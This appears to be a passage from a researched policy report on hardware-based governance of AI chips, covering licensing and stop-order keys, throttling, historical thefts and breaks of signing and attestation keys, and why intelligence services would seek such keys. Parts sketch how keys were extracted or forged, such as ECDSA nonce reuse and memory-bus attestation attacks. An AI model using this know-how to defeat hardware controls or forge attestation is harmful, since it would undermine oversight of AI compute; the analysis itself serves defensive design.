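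If a regulator wants stop orders, it should sign them with a separate key. In the nonce design, the licensing key has to stay online, but a disablement key might go unused for years, so it could stay offline in a vault. If one key did both jobs, the regulator's most exposed machines would hold a key that could stop every chip. Requiring several parties to approve each stop order would add protection.

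A delay before a stop order takes effect would give owners and the regulator time to notice a forgery. Anderson and Fuloria suggest that electricity meters wait about 14 days after an order to switch a customer to prepayment. A chip with a seven-day license would lose permission to run long before such a delay ended, so the stop order would be pointless. A delay of a few hours or a day would still be useful, but it would have to cover every signed message that can have the same effect as a stop order. Anderson and Fuloria warn that an attacker could skip the off command and set a price so high that the customer's credit quickly runs out. The equivalent for a chip might be a firmware update that makes the chip's meter count a hundred clock cycles for every real one.

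The paper also describes equipment that would sign only a few thousand customer transfers a day. If the regulator's machine had a limit of 5,000 stop orders a day, an attacker using it would need 200 days to stop a million chips. The limit protects chips only while the key stays inside the machine, because a thief with a copy can sign at any speed.

Chips could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes "throttling actions" that limit one function, such as memory transfers, or slow the whole chip. According to Ansari, a RAND design would cut unlicensed chips to 1 percent of their performance. That would reduce the cost of an outage by only 1 percent, although a chip that is still running may be easier to restore. A floor of 50 percent would halve the cost, but it would also give the holders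 of 466,000 smuggled chips the equivalent of 233,000 at full speed.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more selective minimum, which they call a "baseline ruleset" and compare to a bill of rights. A chip without a valid license could still run in clusters too small to be dangerous, or run workloads that authorities had signed as safe, such as an approved AI model with its safeguards in place. Since nobody could revoke this minimum, neither a hostile regulator nor an attacker who destroyed the licensing key could stop all use of the chips. If approved models made up 70 percent of the fleet's work, a seven-day interruption in licensing would cost about $69 million instead of $230 million.

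The guarantee creates a security risk because it can't be withdrawn. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could reliably fix a loophole in the baseline later, and that people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its approval. The small-cluster rule also depends on keeping clusters from working together. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, which suggests that limits on cluster size and bandwidth may become less effective. The key that signs approved workloads would be another governance key to protect, and a forged approval would never expire, unlike a forged license.

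A one-time emergency reserve would be a more modest alternative. Anderson and Fuloria note that many prepayment meters let a customer press a button for about 20 extra kilowatt-hours when the credit runs out. A chip could similarly hold 14 days of running time that its owner could release once without a signature, and a fuse would record the use. This would carry lawful owners through most of the outages priced above, while giving a smuggler less than 1 percent of a five-year working life. But if an emergency required every chip to stop, owners could keep running theirs for two more weeks.

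## How have comparable keys been stolen or broken before?

Since no AI chip licensing key is in use, the best evidence of how a regulator might lose one comes from keys that protect logins, websites, game consoles and ordinary processors. Intruders copied some of these keys. At DigiNotar, a Dutch company, an intruder used the keys without copying them. Sony and AMD made cryptographic mistakes that meant attackers didn't need to steal a key, and researchers have extracted other keys from working processors.

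### Keys copied from their owners

In March 2011, intruders broke into RSA Security. Tens of millions of people, including employees of many companies, used its SecurID tokens to log in. Each token displayed a six-digit code that it kept recalculating from a secret number. The intruders stole these secret numbers, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyberattacks. Someone who had a token's secret number could calculate its codes without holding the token, though a login usually also required a PIN.

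RSA detected the attack but underestimated the danger to its customers. In a March 17 letter quoted in eWeek's *RSA Warns SecurID Customers of Data Breach*, chairman Art Coviello wrote that the company's security systems had identified the attack in progress. RSA was still "confident that the information extracted does not enable a successful direct attack" on customers, according to Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks*. On June 2, RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, according to IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011).

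RSA could repair the damage only by replacing its customers' tokens. Lockheed replaced 45,000 tokens, and RSA had still not told customers exactly what the thieves took, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. Replacing every token would have cost about $52 million, according to eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*. The same sum would buy fewer than 1,700 AI chips at $31,000 each, so replacing a fleet of chips would be prohibitively expensive.

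Microsoft learned that it had lost a key only after a customer reported strange activity. The key, created in 2016, signed tokens, which are small files that prove to Microsoft's mail servers that a user has logged in. From mid-May 2023 at the latest, a group known as Storm-0558, which the Cyber Safety Review Board links to China, forged tokens with the key and read mail at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It may have started earlier, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

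The State Department detected the intrusion on June 15. It had paid extra for a log of every access to its mailboxes, and its staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access. Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or compromised someone's device. On June 26 it realized that the attackers were using tokens that carried a valid Microsoft signature but that its identity system had never issued.

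Microsoft then stopped the forgeries quickly. The Board dates the key's cancellation to June 24, although it also says Microsoft discovered the forgery two days later. Either date is less than two weeks after the first alert. Microsoft's own servers checked the tokens, so the company could reject the key without asking customers to do anything. After that, any further use of the key was certain to be hostile, which helped investigators find the victims. A regulator could not cancel a key this way if each chip stored its own trust anchor.

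The stolen key was more useful because Microsoft had not retired it in March 2021 as planned. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys that year after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage, and it had no alarm to warn staff about old keys. A regulator might be just as reluctant to replace its keys if an earlier replacement had shut down lawful chips.

The other failure was a flaw in the software that checked tokens. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but the software also accepted it for business and government mailboxes. Petrie's proposal to use different keys for different batches of chips would fail in the same way if the chips did not check which batch a key was for.

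Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from theft by an insider to an attack with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the attackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It later admitted to the Board that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and corrected the announcement in March 2024. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

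Extortionists announce what they have stolen because they want something for it. In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and published files that included two code-signing certificates with their private keys. The certificates were for signing Windows software such as graphics drivers, not the firmware that Nvidia's chips load. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working. Within days, researchers found malware signed with the stolen certificates. Administrators could add rules to block the certificates, but Windows did not reject them by default.

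Expiry dates don't help if the device that checks the signature ignores them. An offline chip might be unable to enforce them, because its owner could control the date it uses. Petrie's licenses avoid this problem by counting clock cycles instead. Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia remove the cryptocurrency-mining limits from its graphics cards, so criminals have already used a break-in at Nvidia to try to lift a restriction on its chips.

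The closest precedent for the theft of an AI chip's firmware-signing key is the April 2023 breach of MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, report that the ransomware group Money Message released a 1.5-terabyte archive of the company's data. The archive contained 27 firmware-signing keys for 57 products and four private keys, affecting 116 devices, for Boot Guard, Intel's form of secure boot. An attacker who has a leaked Boot Guard key and can write to the firmware's memory can install malicious firmware that passes Boot Guard's check.

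MSI could not easily revoke the Boot Guard keys, because a digest of the trusted key is fused into each computer's hardware. Matrosov and Pagani searched a large collection of firmware and found that in 2025 companies were still releasing firmware that relied on leaked keys.

Some Boot Guard keys leaked without a ransom demand. In October 2022, a GitHub user posted six gigabytes of firmware material that included five of them, and the upload as a whole affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. It remains unclear whether this was a mistake or an attack. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani found two more keys in a firmware update for Clevo computers, and Clevo had apparently sent the private keys to its customers.

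### An intruder at the signing service

DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that signs the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. It kept its keys in a hardware security module, so an intruder who wanted signatures had to use the module to make them. *Black Tulip* (2012), Fox-IT's report on its investigation for the Dutch government, describes how an intruder entered through outdated web servers on June 17, 2011, and reached the protected part of the network on July 1. The intruder eventually controlled all eight servers that managed the company's certificate authorities, and obtained the first false certificate on July 10.

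DigiNotar's signing module would sign only after staff had activated a key with a smartcard. But several keys were already active because DigiNotar's servers used them to sign routine lists of canceled certificates. Fox-IT could rule out compromise for only one of the certificate authorities, whose smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. A licensing key that signs day and night would be exposed in the same way, since an intruder would never have to wait for someone to activate it.

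DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on July 19, when staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with office records. They canceled the ones they found, but the intruder made another 124 the next day. By the end of July the company believed it had contained the attack. It did not promptly inform customers or the authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip* by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

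The public learned of the attack on August 28, 40 days after DigiNotar did. A Gmail user in Iran posted a warning displayed by the Chrome browser, which had an extra check for Google's own certificates. An attacker had been using a false certificate to intercept traffic meant for Google. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran, though several users can share an address and one user may use more than one.

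Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled and the security module's own log disappeared whenever someone switched the module off. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on September 3, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared the company bankrupt on September 20. Its legitimate customers had to replace their certificates.

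A regulator that lost its signing records would face the same choice between accepting unknown forgeries and canceling every license. On September 1, DigiNotar partly remedied the problem by changing the service that browsers consult about certificates so that the service approved only certificates in the company's records. Offline chips could not consult such a service.

### Weak cryptography and careless handling

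Sony exposed the signing key of its PlayStation 3 by mistake, without a break-in. The console, released in 2006, used ECDSA signatures to decide which software to run. Each ECDSA signature needs a new secret random number, but Sony reused the same one. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow showed that this mistake revealed the private key.

The mathematics is short. A signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, that satisfy

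*sk* = *z* + *rd* (mod *n*),

where *z* is a digest of the message, *n* is a fixed public number, *d* is the private key and *k* is the random number. One signature gives one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*, which is not enough to find either. Two signatures made with the same *k* give two equations with the same two unknowns, and anyone can solve them.

Sony issued new firmware with new keys, but it could not replace the key for an early boot stage in consoles it had already sold. Owners could also refuse the update, and those who wanted to run unapproved software had a reason to.

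Petrie's 2025 design also uses ECDSA, and its licensing service would need about 23,000 new values of *k* every second. If the random number generator works properly, the chance of any repeat among 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> signatures is far below one in 10<sup>50</sup>. But a faulty generator could repeat a value, and a single repeat could be enough to expose the private key to the people receiving the signatures, who would include those with most to gain from it. Engineers can avoid relying on a generator by calculating *k* from the private key and the message, a standard method that gives different messages different values.

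High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed to prevent copying, encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Its master key is a 40-by-40 table of 56-bit numbers, or about 11 kilobytes. Every licensed device received secrets calculated by adding up selected entries from the table. Cryptographers warned in 2001 that the secrets of about 40 devices would provide enough equations to recover the whole table.

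In September 2010 someone anonymously published the HDCP master key table, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine. Nobody has publicly established whether the person stole it or calculated it. HDCP had a blacklist for compromised devices, but anyone with the master key could make a new set of valid device secrets whenever the industry blocked an old one. Later versions of HDCP use different cryptography, but this did not help equipment that supported only the old version.

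Petrie's alternative security blocks each share a secret with the authorizer. A regulator might want to calculate all those secrets from one master key to avoid storing billions of them. A sound derivation method would prevent chip owners from working backward to the master key, as was possible with HDCP, but a thief who copied the master key could still calculate every block's secret.

AMD's mistake let attackers forge its signatures without its private key. AMD signs updates to its processors' microcode, which controls how they carry out instructions. As in most signature schemes, the signature covers a short digest of the update. If two updates have the same digest, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Designers therefore calculate the digest with a hash function that makes such pairs practically impossible to find.

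AMD used a different function, called CMAC, which is safe for this purpose only while its key stays secret. Every processor had to contain the key, so extracting it from one would expose the others. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google researchers who found that AMD had used an example key published in a US government standard, from the first generation of Zen processors until at least the fourth. With that key, the researchers made their own microcode that the processors accepted as AMD's. Loading it requires administrator control of the computer, which the owner of an AI chip would normally have.

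Google reported the flaw, known as EntrySign, on September 25, 2024, more than seven years after the first Zen processors went on sale. AMD gave its customers a fix in December, and the companies announced the flaw on February 3, 2025. AMD could replace the faulty check because it was partly in software.

Installing the fix has taken much longer. *EntrySign* (April 2026), from the Linux maker Ubuntu, explains that a full repair requires new firmware from each computer's manufacturer. Computers without it cannot use microcode in the new signature format. The last release they can use dates from October 2025, so owners who do not install the firmware also miss later security fixes. A similar mistake in Petrie's hardwired security blocks would be permanent.

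Computer makers were even less careful in a case called PKfail. American Megatrends International, which supplies firmware to computer makers, included test keys for Secure Boot, the system that decides which software may start a computer. It labeled some of them "DO NOT TRUST" and expected manufacturers to replace them, but many didn't. *PKfail* (2024), by the firmware security company Binarly, found untrusted keys in more than 10 percent of the firmware it examined and listed almost 900 affected devices. The earliest affected firmware dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024.

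Someone, apparently an employee of a company that builds computers for other brands, had posted at least one of the private keys on GitHub in a file protected by a four-character password. Anyone who obtained the key could bypass Secure Boot on every device that trusted it.

Accounts differ on when the key leaked and when Binarly found it. TechSpot's *Secure Boot rendered useless over 200 PC models* dates the leak to late 2022, while Matrosov and Pagani date it to 2023. According to Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024), Binarly found the key in January 2023, but Binarly wrote in its July 2024 announcement that it noticed the leak "earlier this year". Whichever dates are right, the key was public for months before manufacturers began to remove it.

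Binarly then let the public upload firmware for testing. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 files, or 7.8 percent. Pagani gives the figure as 8.5 percent because he divides by the number of safe files alone. The leaked key was in 230 of the 791 files. The affected products included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. Manufacturers could repair these products with a firmware update, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected device among those released that year.

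Acer's firmware had six Secure Boot master keys, and Lenovo's had 154. Fewer keys are easier to guard, but each loss affects more devices. A regulator that gives each batch of chips its own key would face the same trade-off.

### Keys extracted from hardware

Attestation keys are harder to protect from a chip's owner, who has the hardware that contains them. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, which encrypts a program's data so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The processor uses an attestation key to sign a report that this protection is on. In 2025, several research teams defeated this protection by placing a device between the processor and its memory and recording the encrypted traffic.

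One such attack, WireTap, took less than 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. It worked on older Intel servers and became public on September 30, 2025. Four weeks later, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the method to newer Intel and AMD servers, also for under $1,000. An earlier attack of this kind had needed equipment worth about $170,000. Intel's memory encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. The TEE.fail team used these repetitions to recover an attestation key from a fully updated server, and the key let them sign false reports that Intel's verification accepted.

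The attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's chips. After forging the Intel report, Chuang and colleagues could present an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own and run AI workloads without protection. The Nvidia report was genuine, so they did not need to extract a key from an Nvidia chip. With the Intel report forged, nothing reliable connected the Nvidia report to the computer that presented it.

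An owner could use the same trick to mislead a regulator about which computer a chip is in. The owner could not report chips that don't exist, because a real Nvidia chip must still sign each report. A location check based on response time should also still work if the chip itself signs the reply, but it would be much weaker if it relied on the host computer to answer for its chips.

Neither manufacturer plans to fix the weakness in existing products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel (2025) both treat physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products are meant to resist. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption. Some users of the technology now require proof that a server is in a secure data center before they trust its reports, but this doesn't help a regulator who wants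 to use attestation to find out where the chip is.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret seed from which an AMD EPYC Milan server processor derives its attestation keys. Each processor has a different seed. To obtain the key for firmware version *v*, which ranges from 0 to 255, the processor first hashes the seed 255 − *v* times. Hashing cannot practically be reversed, so someone who breaks into old firmware can calculate keys for even older versions but not for newer ones, while someone with the seed can calculate the keys for every version.

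Shen and Qin first exploited a flaw in how the processor loads firmware to run their own code on its security processor. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from writing to them. Write access was enough to work out the seed, and one of their two methods also replaced the public key the processor uses to check firmware. They could then forge reports that the processor was running any firmware version, including one with all the latest fixes.

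The researchers reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026. Most of their proposed fixes would change the hardware or its permanent code, so they would protect future processors but not those already sold.

The attack has to run on each processor separately, but repeating it in software takes little effort. If an AI chip had a similar flaw, its owner could avoid the cost per chip that makes physical attacks unattractive for large fleets. The case also suggests a risk in Petrie's 2024 design, in which firmware records used licenses by writing to fuses. The chip would have to allow those writes while blocking writes to the fuses that hold its secrets or trust anchor.

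### The cases compared

| Case | What attackers obtained | How long it went unnoticed | Who noticed or revealed it | What it allowed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDCP, 2010 | Master key | Unknown | An anonymous publisher | Making valid device secrets | New version for new equipment only |
| PlayStation 3, 2010 | Signing key | Four years, as a flaw | Outside hackers | Running unapproved software | Partial |
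| RSA SecurID, 2011 | Token secrets | Caught in progress; use confirmed after 11 weeks | RSA | Calculating login codes | New tokens |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Use of signing keys | 9 days after the first false certificate; 40 more until public | DigiNotar, then a Gmail user | Impersonating websites | Browsers withdrew trust; the company failed |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Two code-signing keys | Days | The thieves | Signing malware as Nvidia | Extra blocking rules |
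| MSI, 2023 | Boot Guard and firmware keys | Unclear, probably weeks at most | The thieves | Signing malicious firmware | Very difficult for fused keys |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Login-signing key | Theft undated; at least a month of use | US State Department | Reading almost any Exchange Online mailbox | Less than two weeks |
| PKfail, 2024 | A Secure Boot master key | Test keys in products for 12 years | Binarly | Bypassing Secure Boot | Firmware updates |
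| AMD microcode, 2025 | A way to forge signatures | Over seven years, as a flaw | Google | Changing how a processor works | Firmware updates, still incomplete in 2026 |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel attestation key | No earlier use known | University researchers | False reports, including for Nvidia chips | None planned for existing hardware |
| AMD Milan, 2026 | Seed for attestation keys | About five years, as a flaw | Academic researchers | False reports for any firmware version | Mostly in future hardware |

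How hard the repair was depended mainly on where the trusted key was stored. Microsoft canceled its key on its own servers in days, and browser makers removed DigiNotar in a software update. PKfail and the AMD microcode flaw required owners to install new firmware, which takes months or years and never reaches every machine. Manufacturers had no practical way to replace keys they had fused into the hardware. This pattern is likely to hold for AI chips because it follows from how devices check signatures, and the pattern makes the hardwired anchors in Petrie's 2025 design the hardest to repair.

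These attackers took keys from company networks, misused a working signing service, or exploited mistakes in design and manufacture. None is known to have defeated a sound signature scheme that its owner was using correctly. Stronger cryptographic algorithms alone would not have protected RSA, DigiNotar, MSI or Microsoft.

The table can't show how often keys fail, because it leaves out the many keys that nobody has stolen and probably some thefts that never became public. The theft of SIM-card keys from the manufacturer Gemalto, for instance, became public only through leaked intelligence documents. Storm-0558 might have read mail for much longer if the State Department had not bought the extra log and written a rule to search it.

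## Why would intelligence services want these keys?

A state could use a stolen governance key secretly in peacetime, as a threat in a crisis and as a weapon in war. Nobody has reported the theft of a key that controls AI chips, though firmware-signing keys in general are at risk. The argument that a government would try to steal one is based on the published designs and on how intelligence services have used other keys and other hidden access.

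### From quiet use to open attack

In peacetime, a stolen licensing key would let a state run restricted chips without the regulator's permission. An intelligence service could supply its own country's laboratories, so it would not need to find customers who might reveal the theft. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), the chips thought to have been smuggled into China would be enough to build one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

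A firmware-signing key might be more useful to an intelligence service. The service could sign firmware that copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, while the chip keeps working normally. This is an inference from how firmware works, and the service would still need a way to install the firmware and get the data out of the building.

In a crisis, a state with a disablement key could threaten to shut down an opponent's data centers. It could easily prove that it had the key by signing a random number chosen by the opponent. But the opponent would then know which key to replace and could start at once. The threat is therefore strongest against chips that take months to re-key or cannot be re-keyed.

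In war, the state could carry out its threat to stop the chips. A government at war would care more about what the chips were being used for than about their owners' lost rental income. Aarne and Petrie write that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls those AI systems has de facto control of the country. A stop order gives much less control than that. Armed forces could also protect themselves by using chips that are offline or have no off-switch, but commercial data centers would be more exposed.

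### What services have done before

The nearest precedent for a state stealing keys in bulk is the operation against Gemalto, then the world's largest maker of SIM cards. Each card holds a secret key that the phone company also stores, and anyone with that key may be able to decrypt the phone's traffic. In February 2015, The Intercept published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). In them, the British agency GCHQ described breaking into Gemalto's network in 2010. GCHQ and the NSA also searched the email of people at SIM makers and phone companies for files of keys being sent to customers. In one two-week period, six email addresses yielded 85,000 keys.

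Gemalto investigated and announced within a week that the operation had probably happened. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. The dispute is mainly over how many keys were stolen. The operation stayed secret for about five years because an agency can record a call and decrypt it later without leaving a trace on the phone network. A forged license would be similarly hard to detect if the chip using it sat in a building the regulator never visits.

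In 1970, the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and weakened many of the products it sold. More than 120 countries were customers. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the details in 2020, working from an internal CIA history. An intelligence service that secretly controlled a chip maker would likewise not need to steal its firmware-signing key.

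Using the intelligence nearly gave the operation away. After a bombing in Berlin in 1986, President Reagan publicly described the contents of Libyan messages, which made other customers wonder how he knew. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months. Several countries suspended their contracts, although Iran soon resumed buying, according to the CIA history. The Soviet Union and China had never trusted the company enough to buy from it.

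Volt Typhoon is a precedent for gaining access to another country's systems and then waiting. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies wrote that this Chinese state-sponsored group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and had been inside some of them for at least five years. The targets had little value for ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis or war. China denies involvement. The agencies have strong evidence of the intrusions but weaker evidence of their purpose, because the group has not carried out such an attack.

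### Saving a key or using it early

Every use of a stolen key risks revealing the theft. Storm-0558 used its key to access live mailboxes and lost it within weeks of the first alert. A service that wants a key for wartime therefore has good reason not to use it earlier, but the regulator might replace the key before then.

To compare these pressures, suppose a service sees a 5 percent chance each year of a crisis serious enough to justify using the key. If no crisis comes that year, the regulator may replace the key before one does.

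| Yearly chance that the key is replaced | Chance that a crisis comes while the key still works | How much more valuable use in a crisis must be to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Any amount |
| 2% | 72% | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 21% | 4.8 times |
| 50% | 10% | 10.5 times |

With replacement at 2 percent a year, the service would wait unless using the key today were nearly as valuable as using it in a crisis. At 50 percent, it would probably use the key now for whatever it could gain. In peacetime that would often mean forging licenses, because a mass shutdown would be close to an act of war.

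Re-keying is more destabilizing when it begins during a crisis. If the regulator announces that every chip will have a new key within a week, a hostile service that has stolen the old key must decide within that week whether to attack or lose the ability to. Replacing keys on a regular peacetime schedule gives a thief less to lose at any one time. If a chip can never change its trust anchor, the thief faces no deadline but can use the stolen key against that chip permanently.

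### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons pose a similar problem of control. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks installed on American weapons in Europe, some of which allied troops would deliver in a war. The Americans kept the codes, so an ally who seized a weapon could not simply use it.

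The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma. Commanders want a weapon to always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. If only one person has the code, killing that person could disarm the country, but if many people have it, one of them might misuse it.

Military organizations have tended to worry more about the first failure. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that the lock would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Britain's missile submarines have no such lock, and their crews can launch without a code from London.

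A regulator would have the same incentive, because lawful owners would complain about every license that arrived late, while a stolen key might cause no visible trouble for years. Officials might then make extra copies of the key or cut back on the checks before each signature.

The comparison is less reassuring for disablement keys. Someone who steals an arming code still has to reach a weapon under armed guard, but a stolen disablement key works on chips the thief has never been near. Permissive action links also prevent unauthorized use, whereas a disablement key lets its holder interrupt lawful use. The links are therefore a better model for chip licensing than for stop orders.

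### Orders to sign, and people on the inside

A government may not need to steal a key if the holder is in its territory. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small email provider that Snowden had used, to hand over the private key protecting all its customers' connections. The owner first supplied the key as 11 pages of tiny print, then provided a usable copy after the court fined him $5,000 a day. He also shut the service down.

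In 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel a company to sign such software. A company can also respond to a government demand by refusing to sell the product. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Apple switched off encrypted cloud storage in Britain after a secret British demand for access to it. A chip maker cannot withdraw chips it has already sold.

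China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Foreign buyers of Chinese chips therefore have as much reason as Chinese buyers of American chips to worry that a government will compel a key holder to sign. Tamper-resistant hardware would not protect either group, because the people operating it would be authorized to sign.

An intelligence service might also recruit or deceive someone with authority over the key. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had determined that she was passing information to Beijing, and the Associated Press story *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) adds that the FBI was investigating. China denied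 trying to ensnare him, and Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised its secrets. None of the reports mentions signing keys. A chief executive would not normally handle a signing key, but can influence who does and how carefully they work.

Nvidia's board responded by creating a standing committee on national security and export controls. The company's national security and trade compliance teams will report directly to the committee, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026). This makes it harder for one executive to overrule those teams.

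### Suspicion without a theft

Buyers can act on the fear of an off-switch even if there isn't one. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's announcement, which cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's location and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might control devices remotely and suggested domestic chips for sensitive posts.

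The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. Under Chinese law, a summons can lead to a penalty but is not one itself. In 2023 the American memory maker Micron failed a Chinese security review, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from it. *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025) quoted experts who considered the summons consistent with practice elsewhere.

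Nvidia denied the accusation the same day and published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on August 5. In it, Nvidia calls such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and argues that they create single points of failure. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of 1993 that gave the government a way to decrypt users' messages. But the best-known flaw in Clipper, which a researcher published in 1994, came from a 16-bit check with only 65,536 possible values. Users could exploit it to keep the encryption and shut the government out. In chip governance, the equivalent would be a smuggler evading a license, not a thief taking over other people's chips.

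Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA is widely believed to have weakened deliberately, supports Nvidia's argument better. Juniper Networks used it in firewalls. In 2015 the company disclosed that intruders had changed its code, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced a number on which the suspected backdoor depended. This turned a suspected NSA backdoor into one that let whoever knew the secret behind the new number decrypt customers' traffic.

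Even if Nvidia's denial is true, Chinese buyers could still be exposed. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper family as the H100, which loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia, or anyone with its signing key, could therefore write a kill switch later and deliver it as an update. Chinese owners could protect themselves by testing updates and keeping the chips offline, but they would have to forgo security fixes or accept some risk.

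Aarne and Petrie suggest that mutually suspicious countries could design the security hardware together, or put two processors in each device, one from each side. The device would lock if the processors disagreed, which would stop either side from secretly unlocking the chip. But someone with a backdoor into one processor could deliberately cause a disagreement and lock the device, so the arrangement seems to make sabotage easier.

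Chinese purchases since then have been small compared with what Washington has allowed. In July 2026, six months after the United States opened the way for H200 sales, China reportedly planned to let companies buy a limited number, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained how many they needed and why (The Straits Times, 2026, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*). The commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its US license but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

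By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25, but said it had stopped shipping them. At $31,000 per chip, that revenue would cover fewer than 80,000 chips, so either Nvidia sold most of the 600,000 in other quarters or the count is too high.

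It is hard to tell how much of this reluctance comes from fear of backdoors, because China also wants customers for its own chip makers. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the July decision as temporary relief for companies short of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the goal. The two motives support each other, since an official who wants to protect domestic chip makers can cite the security risk.

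The dispute shows that governance keys can cause problems before any are stolen. A licensing system cannot restrict a target that refuses to buy the chips it covers. Ansari already expects a few manufacturers to dominate chip production, and therefore be able to build in controls, for only a short period. Suspicion of those controls gives other countries a reason to shorten it. A hostile service could easily add to the suspicion by claiming to have stolen a key, even if it had not.

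### Would mutual vulnerability keep the peace?

Some researchers see possible benefits in letting rival states switch off each other's chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a "mutual veto" in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power by withholding operating licenses. A country falling behind could use this threat to negotiate for a slower pace or a share of the technology. They compare this to a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called MAIM, in which states refrain from racing for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage the attempt. Disabled chips can be turned back on, so a mistake would do far less harm than one involving nuclear weapons.

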